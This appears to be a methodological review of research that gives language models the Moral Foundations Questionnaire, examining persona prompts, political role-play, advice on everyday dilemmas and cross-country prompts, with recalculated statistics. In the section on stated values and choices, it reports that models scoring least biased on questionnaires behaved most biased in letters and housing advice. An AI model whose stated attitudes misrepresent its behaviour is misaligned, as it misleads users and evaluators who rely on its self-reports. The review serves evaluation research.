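Personas would provide the differences between respondents that repeated runs lack. A researcher would give one model the same set of personas for the MFQ and the scenes, in separate conversations so that it cannot copy its earlier numbers. If the persona with the highest purity score also rates the purity scenes most harshly, the agreement must come from how the model interprets the persona. Costa and colleagues published MFQ ratings for 100 personas, which would supply the MFQ half of the study. With 100 personas, a correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval of about .34 to .63, which is precise enough to distinguish the human pattern from no relationship.

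Agreement across personas would not show that the model has values of its own, because it could apply a stereotype of religious people to both instruments. It would also help to check whether purity scores predict purity ratings better than they predict fairness or loyalty ratings, because personas who are strict about everything could produce high correlations for all foundations.

For the model without a persona, the relevant comparison is between its average profiles on the two instruments. A researcher can average scores over many runs and several wordings, compare each foundation's score with human scores on the same instrument, and check whether the differences have the same signs and order on both instruments. With only five foundations, one mismatch can change the result considerably, so each score needs a range that includes the effects of wording and scale direction.

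Steering could test this relationship causally. Yu and colleagues showed that adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations raises the foundation's MFQ-2 score. If the same direction also made the model rate scenes about that foundation more harshly, but barely changed its ratings of other scenes, then the two instruments' scores would share an influence inside the model. The test would have to exclude any scenes used to derive the direction.

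### From vignettes to advice

Jung and colleagues object that vignettes, like questionnaires, use fixed answer options and do not resemble what people ask language models to do. They therefore tested whether a model's MFQ scores predict the advice it gives on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager.

The dilemmas on care, fairness and loyalty came from DailyDilemmas, an existing collection, and those on authority and purity came from advice forums on Reddit. Each dilemma involves an action that either supports a foundation or violates it. The model gave its advice in free text, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored the action, opposed it or was ambiguous. A model's advice score is the share of dilemmas in which it recommended an action that supports the foundation or advised against one that violates it. For example, a model that tells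 people not to stand up to their bosses scores high on authority.

For each foundation, the researchers ranked the models by MFQ score and by advice score. In an earlier version of the paper, with 13 models, they left out Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, because it did not follow the advice task's instructions. They described the rank correlations across the other 12 as negative or weakly positive. In the final version, with 17 models, they still conclude that questionnaire scores do not align with how models behave.

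The earlier version also lists the advice scores of those 12 models.

| Foundation | Average advice score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .56 | .44 (Gemma 3 1B) | .64 (Qwen3 4B) |
| Fairness | .65 | .59 (Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B) | .71 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Loyalty | .36 | .32 (Qwen 2.5 32B) | .45 (Qwen3 4B) |
| Authority | .27 | .23 (Gemma 3 1B) | .34 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Purity | .51 | .39 (Gemma 3 1B) | .57 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

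The dilemmas for each foundation are different, and some may have an obvious answer, so the averages do not show that these models value fairness more than authority. The correlations depend only on how models differ on the same dilemmas, and those differences are small. On authority, the models' scores have a standard deviation of .03.

Errors in judging the advice can easily hide such small differences. Two of the researchers labeled 100 answers by hand, and GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs 88% of the time. If the other 12% were random reversals, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would be measured as 7.6 points. Errors that depend on a model's style could change the models' ranking. Ambiguous advice also appears to count against the foundation, so a model that lays out both sides would score low on every foundation.

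### How much the advice results prove

With 12 models, an observed correlation of .10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.50 to .64, which includes the whole range found for people's vignette ratings. Jung and colleagues also did not ask people for advice on the same dilemmas, so nobody knows how well the MFQ would predict human advice. The results don't justify relying on the questionnaire to predict a model's advice, but they are too imprecise to show that it has no predictive value.

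The same caution applies to the study's more favorable results. Across the 13 models in the earlier version, those with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (rank correlation .43). Those with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.28). Jung and colleagues treat both results as support for the questionnaires because psychologists find similar relationships in people. With 13 models, however, a rank correlation must reach about .56 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so neither result is significant.

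The way the researchers matched the scores may also have hidden a relationship. A dilemma usually sets one value against another, so the relative weight of the two should matter more than the score for either one. Suppose one model scores 4 on loyalty and 5 on care, and another scores 3 on loyalty and 2 on care. In a dilemma between loyalty and care, the first should favor care and the second should favor loyalty. Ranking the models by loyalty alone would predict the opposite. The difference between a model's scores on the two values would be a better predictor, but using it requires labeling both values in each dilemma.

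Model size may also affect the advice scores. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the 12 models in the table, had the lowest advice score on three of the five foundations. It may give vaguer advice because it is less capable, regardless of its questionnaire answers. Comparing models of similar size, or the same model with different personas, would reduce the effect of size.

### Stated values and choices

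The gap was more serious in the same study's tests of sexism and racism. Jung and colleagues tested for sexism by comparing the words that models used in reference letters for men and women, and for racism by measuring whether models recommended better-off neighborhoods to white users than to Black users. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were negative, and in some cases strong, with the most biased models tending to have the lowest scores.

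Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons. A blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger responses learned in safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Fixed answer options may also produce different responses than open-ended requests. Both could affect answers to the MFQ, but probably more for some items than others. A model may answer the item on men's and women's roles cautiously because the topic is sensitive, while answering an item about cruelty much as it would in conversation.

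Model size may also contribute to the negative correlation. Within a model family, larger models tended to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire. In the earlier version's figures, the housing measure rose from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. A very small model might recommend similar neighborhoods to everyone because it makes little use of the information about race. A larger model may be better at using that information and at recognizing which questionnaire answer looks prejudiced. The correlation would then reflect ability as well as a conflict between stated and actual attitudes, but anyone who relied on the questionnaire to choose the less biased model would still pick the more biased one.

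Jung and colleagues recommend developing tests specifically for language models, but suitable items may not be enough. Contreras used statements written for chatbots and still reported a gap between how models described themselves and how they behaved. A high MFQ care score can therefore describe how a model answers questions about care, but a researcher who wants to know how it advises a distressed user has to test its advice.

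## Testing whether political prompts move foundations as politics does in people

Psychologists have measured how differently American liberals and conservatives answer the MFQ. Researchers can therefore tell a language model to answer as a liberal and then as a conservative, and compare the change in its scores with the human difference. Models respond to such prompts, but in three studies they matched human liberals better than human conservatives.

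### How liberals and conservatives differ

In 2009, Graham and colleagues found that conservatives rate the five foundations more evenly than liberals do. Their second study drew on 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives who visited the Project Implicit website. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) reports that sample's averages separately for relevance and agreement items. The table combines the two sets of averages on a scale from 0 to 5.

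| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.76 | 3.20 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 2.22 | 2.52 | +0.30 |
| Authority | 2.42 | 3.23 | +0.81 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 | +1.05 |

Liberals score 1.56 points higher on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones. For conservatives, the difference is only 0.22.

The size of each gap depends on the items and on who answers them. The authority gap is 0.43 on relevance items and 1.20 on agreement items, and the corresponding purity gaps are 0.69 and 1.41. The loyalty gap on relevance items was 0.12 in the Project Implicit sample, but 0.97 in the larger sample from Graham's research group that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. A model should therefore be given the same half of the questionnaire as the people it is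 compared with, and preferably be compared with more than one human sample.

### Four checks

The human pattern gives four things to check in a prompted model:

- Direction: the conservative prompt should lower care and fairness and raise loyalty, authority and purity.
- Size: each gap between the two prompts should be about as large as the human gap.
- Spread: simulated conservatives should differ from one another about as much as real ones do, and so should simulated liberals.
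- Interaction: politics should affect the binding foundations differently from the individualizing ones, by the right amount.

The interaction is a difference between two gaps:

I = (B_con − B_lib) − (C_con − C_lib)

B is the average of the three binding scores, and C is the average of care and fairness. For the people in the table, I = 0.72 − (−0.62) = 1.34.

Here are the human gaps beside those of two made-up models.

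| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.56 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Fairness | −0.69 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Authority | +0.81 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.68 | 2.06 | 0.94 |
| Interaction | 1.34 | 3.88 | 1.32 |

Political prompts shift each of Model A's foundation scores in the same direction as politics does in people, but the differences are three times too large. If a study reported only direction, Model A would appear to match people.

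Model B's interaction almost exactly matches the human one, but its gaps for care and fairness go in the wrong direction. Each of its gaps equals the human gap plus about 0.75, as would happen if the conservative prompt also made the model agree more with statements in general. Anything that raises all five foundations equally cancels out of the interaction. The interaction is therefore useful when a model agrees indiscriminately, but it can look good even when two foundations move in the wrong direction.

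The spread of ratings matters because liberals' and conservatives' ratings overlap. Among real people, ratings of care's relevance have a standard deviation of 0.80 for liberals and 0.95 for conservatives. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen conservative rates care as more relevant than a randomly chosen liberal does in about 32% of comparisons. If Model A's answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, that would happen in about 1 in 400 comparisons.

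A researcher needs many different descriptions of liberals and conservatives to test spread, because repeated runs of one prompt show only how consistent the answers are, and two prompts differ along only one dimension.

### People exaggerate too

A model told to answer as a conservative has much the same task as a liberal who tries to imagine one. Graham, Nosek and Haidt had 2,212 American participants fill in parts of the questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative.

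The participants correctly predicted the direction of the differences between liberals and conservatives but overestimated their size. Averaged over comparisons with their own sample and with a national survey of 1,001 people, the imagined gap was 1.41 points and the real one was 0.57. Even people at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98. The largest errors were about how much conservatives value care and fairness. Real conservatives rated the relevance of care at 3.43, while participants answering as a typical conservative rated it at 2.46. Liberals exaggerated most, but conservatives also exaggerated their own side's views.

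A model given a political prompt might reproduce either how partisans answer or how people think partisans answer. The second is a serious possibility because models learn from text in which people often describe their political opponents. A study that compares a model only with real partisans can detect exaggeration but cannot show whether it follows the same pattern as the human stereotype.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

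Abdulhai and colleagues added sentences such as "You are politically liberal" to the prompt. They then compared the model's scores with the average scores of each political group in three human samples, adding up the absolute differences on the five foundations. The table gives the results for DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, compared with the anonymous internet sample.

| Prompt | Distance from liberals | Distance from moderates | Distance from conservatives |
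|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

Whether the prompts worked depends on the criterion. Compared with no prompt, the liberal prompt moved DaVinci2 closer to liberals (the distance fell from 4.03 to 2.53), but the conservative prompt moved it further from conservatives (the distance rose from 1.23 to 2.44). The American and Korean samples gave the same two results. If the test is instead whether the model ends up nearest to the matching group among liberals, moderates and conservatives, the conservative prompt succeeded but the liberal prompt failed, which left DaVinci2 closer to moderates than to liberals.

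DaVinci2's answers were already close to those of conservatives without a prompt, so a conservative prompt could not bring them much closer and could easily overshoot. The prompt made the model put less weight on fairness, which human conservatives still rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

The other GPT-3 versions (Babbage, Curie and DaVinci3) and PaLM did not move toward the matching groups. This result comes from a t-SNE plot, which reduces the five foundation scores to two dimensions and can distort distances, so it doesn't reliably show how large any shift was. Scoring only each model's most common answers also removes any spread in its responses.

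Abdulhai and colleagues then asked DaVinci2 to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave about $96 on average with the liberal prompt, $93 with no prompt and $24 with the conservative prompt, under which it usually refused to give anything. This is the opposite of the pattern in a meta-analysis they cite, which found American conservatives more charitable than liberals.

### Twelve open-weight models

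Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, tested 12 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Each model completed the questionnaire one item at a time, 50 times without a persona and 50 times with each of three personas (liberal, moderate and conservative). Each persona was a single sentence stating the model's political and ethical position.

The example prompt in the paper lists six answers, numbered 0 to 5, but then asks for a number from 1 to 5. If Münker used that wording throughout, a model that followed the instruction could never answer 0, "strongly disagree", which would raise low scores such as a liberal persona's purity score.

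Münker reports how much the answers of seven of the models varied between runs. The variance averaged .150 without a persona, .184 with the liberal persona, .237 with the conservative persona and .372 with the moderate persona. It fell in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and persona, although Münker writes that personas consistently increased it. Qwen 72B's variance of 1.122 accounts for much of the moderate average, which is .25 without that model.

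This variance is low by human standards, although Münker treats it as a sign that the models represent ideologies inconsistently. Within each political group in the 2009 data, the variance of people's subscores averages about 0.8. Each subscore is an average of items, so the variance of single items must average at least that much. The models playing liberals and conservatives therefore had less than a third of the variance of real liberals and conservatives. Münker notes that lower variance may not be better when a model is meant to represent a population, and calls for human benchmarks.

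Across all 12 models, the liberal personas were on average 0.67 points per foundation from human liberals, and the conservative personas were 0.97 points from human conservatives. For comparison, human liberals and conservatives in the 2009 data were 0.68 points apart.

In at least 8 of the 12 models, the moderate persona's scores were closer to those of American conservatives than the conservative persona's were. This could happen if the models exaggerated conservative views, but the distance between scores doesn't show whether a model's score is too high or too low. Newer models were sometimes worse. Llama 2 70B's conservative persona differed from human conservatives by 0.31 on average, compared with 1.53 for Llama 3 70B.

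Münker concludes that the models lean left, but the distances are weak evidence for this because a model's error when it plays a conservative does not measure its own position. The published distances also leave out the runs without a persona, so readers cannot tell from them whether any of the political prompts worked better than having no prompt.

### Political labels and demographic personas

The most detailed comparison, *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna 30B on agreement items under three conditions. In the first, the prompt did not mention politics. In the second, it asked for answers from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative. In the third, the model played one of 14 liberal and 14 conservative characters, with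 traits that the Pew Research Center had found to be common in each group. One conservative character is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small town in Iowa.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report how far each kind of prompt moved the models' pooled scores from their unprompted level. The gap between liberal and conservative prompts is the conservative shift minus the liberal shift. The table's first two columns show gaps among people on agreement items, from the 2012 stereotype study.

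| | People, as themselves | People, as typical partisans | Models, political label | Models, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | −1.00 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.47 | +1.15 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +1.20 | +2.04 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.41 | +2.12 | +1.50 | +2.57 |
| Interaction | 1.65 | 2.89 | 1.37 | 2.60 |

When given a political label, the models showed a political gap close to the human one on purity, somewhat larger on authority and nearly twice as large on loyalty, but almost no gap on care or fairness. The result resembles Model B's in that the interaction is close to the human one but the difference on the individualizing foundations is wrong or missing.

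The political personas differed in the same direction as real partisans on all five foundations. Their gaps on authority and purity were about twice as large as those between real partisans, and larger than the gaps people imagine. Their gaps on care and fairness were about half as large as the real ones.

The personas' answers also seem to have varied less than people's, even though the characters had different jobs, ages and religions. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report the difference between conservative personas and human conservatives both as a raw score and divided by a pooled standard deviation. For authority, the raw difference is 1.38 and the standardized difference is 2.64, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.52. For purity, it is 0.60. Human conservatives' standard deviations on the same agreement scores are larger, at 0.74 for authority and 1.01 for purity. A pooled standard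 deviation lies between those of the two groups, so the personas' standard deviations were probably below the pooled figures.

Several details complicate the comparison. The label prompt told the models not to emphasize the political theme, which may have weakened the prompt's effect. It is also unclear whether the characters came with a stated political identity, since they did according to the paper's research question but none appears in the printed examples. One of the characters meant to be typical of American liberals runs a startup in Singapore. The results also pool four models, which hides how they differ.

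The paper's table lists models prompted with a conservative label as scoring 0.49 points below human conservatives on purity, but its other entries imply that they scored 0.49 points above. With the sign corrected, these models scored higher than human conservatives on all five foundations, by 0.44 to 0.80 points.

Without any political prompt, the models also scored above both liberals and conservatives on every foundation. Fairness was the only foundation on which these answers differed significantly from the ones the models gave under the conservative label. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see a similarity between the models' default reasoning and the models' idea of conservatism. A simpler explanation is a general tendency to agree, which the researchers mention elsewhere. A model that agrees with most statements will endorse chastity and obedience along with compassion, and its similar scores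 across foundations will look conservative.

### From politics to arguments, and from foundations to politics

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also describe *Moral Mimicry*, a 2023 study by Gabriel Simmons that did not use the questionnaire. Simmons gave models a political identity and a short moral scenario, then had them judge whether an action was justified and argue for that judgment. The models drew more on the foundations associated with the identity in the prompt. Memorized questionnaire answers cannot easily explain this, because the models wrote free text about scenarios. But the study tests only the direction of the shift, because an argument can appeal to loyalty without showing how much weight the writer gives it.

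Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, reversed the test by giving 12 models, from Llama 2 7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a moral profile expressing either agreement or disagreement with a foundation's MFQ items. The models then answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on economic and social axes, each running from −10 to 10.

On average, endorsing care or fairness instead of rejecting it moved the models about 6 points to the economic left and almost 4 points toward social libertarianism. Endorsing a binding foundation moved them 5 to 7 points toward social authoritarianism and 1 to 3 points to the economic right. When the foundation was authority, 11 of the 12 models became more authoritarian and one did not move.

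These results extend the evidence on the direction of the shifts to at least one model from the end of 2025, whereas nearly all the models in the questionnaire studies date from 2024 or earlier. They provide little evidence about the size of the shifts, for two reasons. Few people reject every care item, so the contrast between endorsing and rejecting a whole foundation is far larger than the difference between political groups. Yuan and colleagues also report averages over models that are mostly small and old.

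Models also gave more polarized answers when they had to appeal to someone else than when they answered for themselves. When the model had to play a political strategist choosing answers that would appeal to a voter with the given profile, the shift for authority on the social axis grew from 6.8 to 9.3 points.

### Why a model's own politics is no substitute

Park and colleagues tried a simpler test with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). As psychologists do with people, they asked the model for its political views to check whether its foundation scores matched them. They repeated a survey in which respondents place themselves on a seven-point political scale and then rate the relevance of the five foundations. The model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of 1,030 runs and "moderate" in the rest, so there were no liberal responses to compare.

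When Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the political options, 99.3% of runs chose "strongly liberal". In both versions, the model almost always picked the last option.

This also happens to test how much a label the model chose for itself influences its later answers. The order of the options determined the label, so the choice was effectively random, and the model then rated the moral concerns. These are the relevance scores, with the larger human sample for comparison.

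| | GPT-3.5, "liberal" | GPT-3.5, "conservative" | Gap, GPT-3.5 | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 | 3.84 | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | +0.14 | +0.97 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | −0.02 | +0.93 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 3.07 | +0.19 | +1.44 |

The interaction is 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and 1.64 for people. Park and colleagues describe the small shift as after-the-fact rationalization, in which the model makes later answers consistent with an earlier one. The shift was in the same direction as in people on every foundation except authority, where there was almost no difference. But even in runs where GPT-3.5 gave its politics as strongly liberal, its scores were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals.

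Yu and colleagues also used a single seven-point question, from very liberal to very conservative, to test whether steering changed political views. They measured a change, so a constant preference for one option would partly cancel out. But a model that already answers at one end of the scale has little room to move, which may be one reason the steering rarely had the predicted effect. Asking the question with the options in both orders would show whether this happened.

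Behavior gives a more stable picture of a model's leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 multi-turn role-play scenarios and scored the political traits in their responses from 0 to 20. Liberal traits averaged 16.4 and conservative traits 9.3, with deference to authority (6.1) and orientation to tradition (7.1) among the lowest. Scores were mostly similar across models. These results fit the human liberal pattern of high individualizing and low binding concerns, but they describe default behavior and don't show whether models can represent a conservative accurately when asked to.

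### Knowledge, stereotype or compliance

A political prompt may shift a model's scores because the model has learned how real liberals and conservatives differ, or because it has learned how people describe them. The model may also just be complying with the prompt, for example by agreeing with whatever sounds conservative when told to be conservative. All three explanations predict that most shifts will go in the correct direction, so we need the sizes of the shifts to tell them apart.

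The existing results do not fit well with the idea that models know accurately how conservatives answer. Conservative prompts raised the binding foundations too far in the study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, and they moved DaVinci2's answers away from those of real conservatives. Stereotyping explains the excess and fits DaVinci2's low fairness score and its refusals to donate. But it does not explain why the later models barely lowered care and fairness. People's biggest error about conservatives is to underestimate their compassion, so a model that copied the stereotype should lower care sharply. Safety training may keep a model's care scores high whatever persona it is given. Or conservative prompts may make models agree with more statements of every kind, which would hide a drop in care.

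Consistency with a political word earlier in the text seems to have only a weak effect, at least in GPT-3.5, where the political label the model chose for itself produced about a seventh of the interaction between politics and foundations seen in people. An explicit instruction is a stronger cue, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

Comparing a model's exaggerations with people's could help show whether it has learned real political differences or stereotypes of them. People exaggerate some differences more than others. On relevance items, they imagine a loyalty gap of 0.58, nearly five times the real gap of 0.12. On agreement items, they imagine a purity gap of 2.12, only one and a half times the real gap of 1.41. If a model exaggerates most where people do, it has probably learned the stereotype. If it multiplies every gap by about the same amount, it may have learned the real differences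 and be exaggerating them.

A researcher can also ask the same model to answer as a conservative and to predict the average answers in a survey of conservatives. If the predictions are accurate but the role-played answers are exaggerated, the model has accurate information about conservatives that it does not use when role-playing. Asking for predictions is then the better way to simulate survey results.

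A researcher can test for compliance by varying the strength of the label. In the 2009 sample, the average gap is 0.68 between all liberals and all conservatives, and 1.00 between those at the two ends of the scale. A model that has learned the real differences should separate "slightly conservative" from "very conservative" by a similar proportion, while one that reacts only to the word "conservative" will give nearly the same answers to both. The researcher can also assign the model to an invented party with no known moral views. If the party's name alone raises the loyalty, authority and purity scores, part of the shift comes from being assigned to any group, and the researcher should subtract that part before comparing the model with people.

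## Testing personas that are not political

Psychologists have surveyed liberals and conservatives many times, so researchers know roughly what scores a model should give when prompted to answer as either. Most other personas lack comparable data. Football fans have rarely taken the MFQ as a group, and chief executives rarely answer questionnaires. Researchers can still measure how much a persona changes a model's scores, but they need data from the people described to check whether the new scores are accurate.

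### How far a description moves the scores

Costa and colleagues measured only the movement, using the ratings that 15 models gave while playing 100 personas. For persona p and item q, let μpq be the model's average rating over ten repeats, and σpq the standard deviation of those repeats. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the average of σpq over all personas and items. Moral susceptibility is the average over the 30 items of

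τq = √[Σp (μpq − μ̄q)² / P]

where P is the number of personas and μ̄q is the average of μpq across them. Suppose three personas average 2, 3 and 4 on an item. Their overall mean is 3, and τ is √(2/3) = 0.82. If each persona's repeats have a standard deviation of 0.1, R is 10. A robust model gives much the same answer every time it plays a persona, and a susceptible one gives different personas different answers.

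| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0, 107.7 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.0, 27.7 | 1.04, 0.81 |
| GPT | five versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 9.8 to 14.5 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Llama | 4 Maverick, 4 Scout | 4.4, 4.6 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.1 | 3.3, 4.1 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Grok | 4, 4 Fast | 3.3, 3.3 | 0.77, 0.92 |

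Because R is a reciprocal, it magnifies differences among models that hardly vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an R 33 times that of DeepSeek V3, but both models' answers typically vary by less than a third of a point between repeats. R also grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so values from studies with different temperatures are not comparable. Susceptibility depends less on temperature. R and susceptibility are uncorrelated across the 15 models (r = −.03).

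Model family explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, and size has no systematic effect. Family explains 54% of the variance in susceptibility, which is not significant. Larger versions in a series tend to be slightly more susceptible, by 0.056 points per step, but this trend is not significant either, and Grok 4 Fast is more susceptible than Grok 4.

Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and susceptibility mainly from pre-training on text that all companies share. The evidence for both is thin. Companies differ in their pre-training data, model designs, post-training and the way they run their models, and any of these could cause a difference between families. Sorting 15 models into six families at random would explain 5/14, or 36%, of the variance on average, so the 54%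 found for susceptibility leaves open whether it depends on family. Comparing base models with tuned versions of the same models would be a better test of both claims.

### What susceptibility leaves out

Neither formula uses human data, so a model could get a high susceptibility score by getting every persona wrong in a different way. The table shows the average scores of the 15 models without a persona and with three personas that Costa and colleagues picked because they caused large shifts.

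| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist about Christmas | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore Galatasaray fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Skeptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The fan's high loyalty score is plausible. The traditionalist's description says only that this person firmly believes in celebrating Christmas in December and at no other time, yet it raised the purity score by almost 2.5 points. The statistician's description mentions caution about misreading the results of dimensionality reduction, and it lowered the care score by 1.2 points. Without a survey of how much real statisticians care about suffering, we can't tell whether that drop reflects knowledge of them or a stereotype about cold, analytical people.

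The size of the shifts can be roughly compared with differences between people in the Norwegian survey, because both questionnaires use six-point scales. The survey's published standard deviations and alphas imply how much Norwegians differ on a typical item, if the six items of a foundation all have the same spread.

| Standard deviation per item | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
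|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between personas, average of 15 models | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Between Norwegians | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.29 |

The personas differ from one another about half as much as Norwegians do on care and fairness, and about three-quarters as much on the binding foundations. Some shortfall is expected on every foundation because many of the descriptions give little more than an occupation, and because averaging ten repeats removes noise that the human figures still contain. The shortfall is probably larger for care and fairness because the models already score above 4 out of 5 on both without a persona, which leaves little room to move up. The political personas of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also moved care and fairness scores too little.

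Costa and colleagues conjecture that Claude's training gives it a "more calibrated" picture of how each persona reasons. Claude's answers are more repeatable, but they are calibrated only if they agree with those of the people described. A model that played a caricature in exactly the same way every time would also have a very high R.

### A persona for an average Norwegian

Before trying to match their human target, Andersen and Dichas tested whether personas could move the scores at all, using two descriptions based on moral foundations theory. The individualizing persona cares most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and the binding persona cares most about loyalty, respect for institutions and preserving traditions. They measured the effect with a contrast, which is the interaction from the political tests with the binding persona in place of the conservatives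 and the individualizing persona in place of the liberals. They calculated it from foundation totals, which run from 6 to 36, so its maximum is 60.

They then wrote a neutral persona and measured d², the squared distance from the Norwegian averages, with and without it.

| Model | Contrast | d², no persona | d², neutral persona | Reduction in d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 32.6 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
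| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (d² on normal scale only) | 20.0 | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |
| NorMistral-11B | about 11.5 | failed screening | failed screening | |
| NorMistral-7B | 1.8 | failed screening | failed screening | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4 | failed screening | failed screening | |

The contrast, divided by six to give points per item, is between 3.3 and 5.4 for the three models that passed the attention check, compared with 1.34 between American liberals and conservatives. The two personas nearly restate the questionnaire's items, so these results show that the models can follow a moral description, which is all that Andersen and Dichas wanted from this check. They also write that prompts cannot change the scores of the models that failed. The results for two of those models support this, but NorMistral-11B's scores did change.

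The neutral persona is an adult Norwegian selected at random by a web panel to answer a survey. This person is probably somewhat better educated than average, grew up in a Nordic welfare society, and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the Norwegian population. Andersen and Dichas left a third version out of the comparison because it gave away part of the answer by stating that Norwegians put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations.

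The reductions of 44% to 77% are in squared distance. In ordinary distance, the models moved 25% to 52% closer to the Norwegian averages. That is still a clear improvement, and the persona contained no scores. But a respondent who answers 4 to every item has a d² of 2.0, slightly better than any of the three models in the table with the persona. The word "moderate" may only have pulled answers toward the middle of the scale, where the Norwegian averages lie. The models still passed the attention check, so the persona did not make them ignore the items. A researcher could test whether nationality mattered by running one persona with a moderate outlook and no country, and another with a country and no mention of moderation.

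Andersen and Dichas also measured the distances against the same sample they had used to guide the persona's wording, as they acknowledge. Testing the persona against a second Norwegian sample would show whether the improvement holds beyond the first.

Closeness to the average is also the wrong goal for simulating individuals. Norwegian respondents have an average d² of about 5, so a model at 2 is nearer to the center than most Norwegians. If the model answered a thousand times as the same typical person, its answers would all fall near the center and would not represent the people far from it.

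### When a persona creates the engagement

Qwen3-8B failed the attention check on the reversed scale without a persona but passed it with the neutral persona. Andersen and Dichas connect this to the "cognitive phantoms" that Peereboom and colleagues warned about, which are questionnaire scores that seem to measure a trait when the model has nothing corresponding to it. They suggest that for some models, the questionnaire measures nothing stable until the prompt asks the model to play a respondent.

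If a model responds to the content of the items only when given a persona, the difference between its scores with and without the persona does not measure a shift in its moral profile, because the scores without the persona did not reflect one. This applies to Qwen3-8B on the reversed scale. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions without a persona, so their improvement is easier to interpret.

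The other three models still mostly failed the attention check with the persona. Their chances of passing, averaged over the two scale directions, were 17%, 19% and 33%, compared with 25% for choosing digits at random. Researchers should therefore repeat the check for every persona in both scale directions, and calculate a shift only for models that pass both with and without the persona. It may also help to try a persona with no moral content, such as "You are taking part in a survey", to separate the effect of playing any respondent from the effect of playing a particular one.

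### Nineteen countries

Münker gave the MFQ-2 to six open-weight models, using prompts that each named one of 19 countries, and compared the answers with human data from those countries. For each of the 36 items, Münker used an analysis of variance to test whether a model's answers varied more between countries than between repeated runs for the same country.

| Model | Items that differ by country (p < .05) | Average distance from people |
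|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 2.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 3.49 |

In Münker's table of p-values, 143 of these 216 tests are significant. This contradicts the paper's statement that most were not, and weighs against its claim that the models homogenize moral diversity. For Llama 3.3 70B, another 13 items could not be tested, probably because the answers hardly varied. Only Mistral 7B gave nearly the same answers for every country.

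Statistical significance shows that the answers changed, but it is a poor measure of how much they changed and doesn't show in which direction. The models could still understate the differences between countries, as Münker's plots suggest Llama 3.1 8B does.

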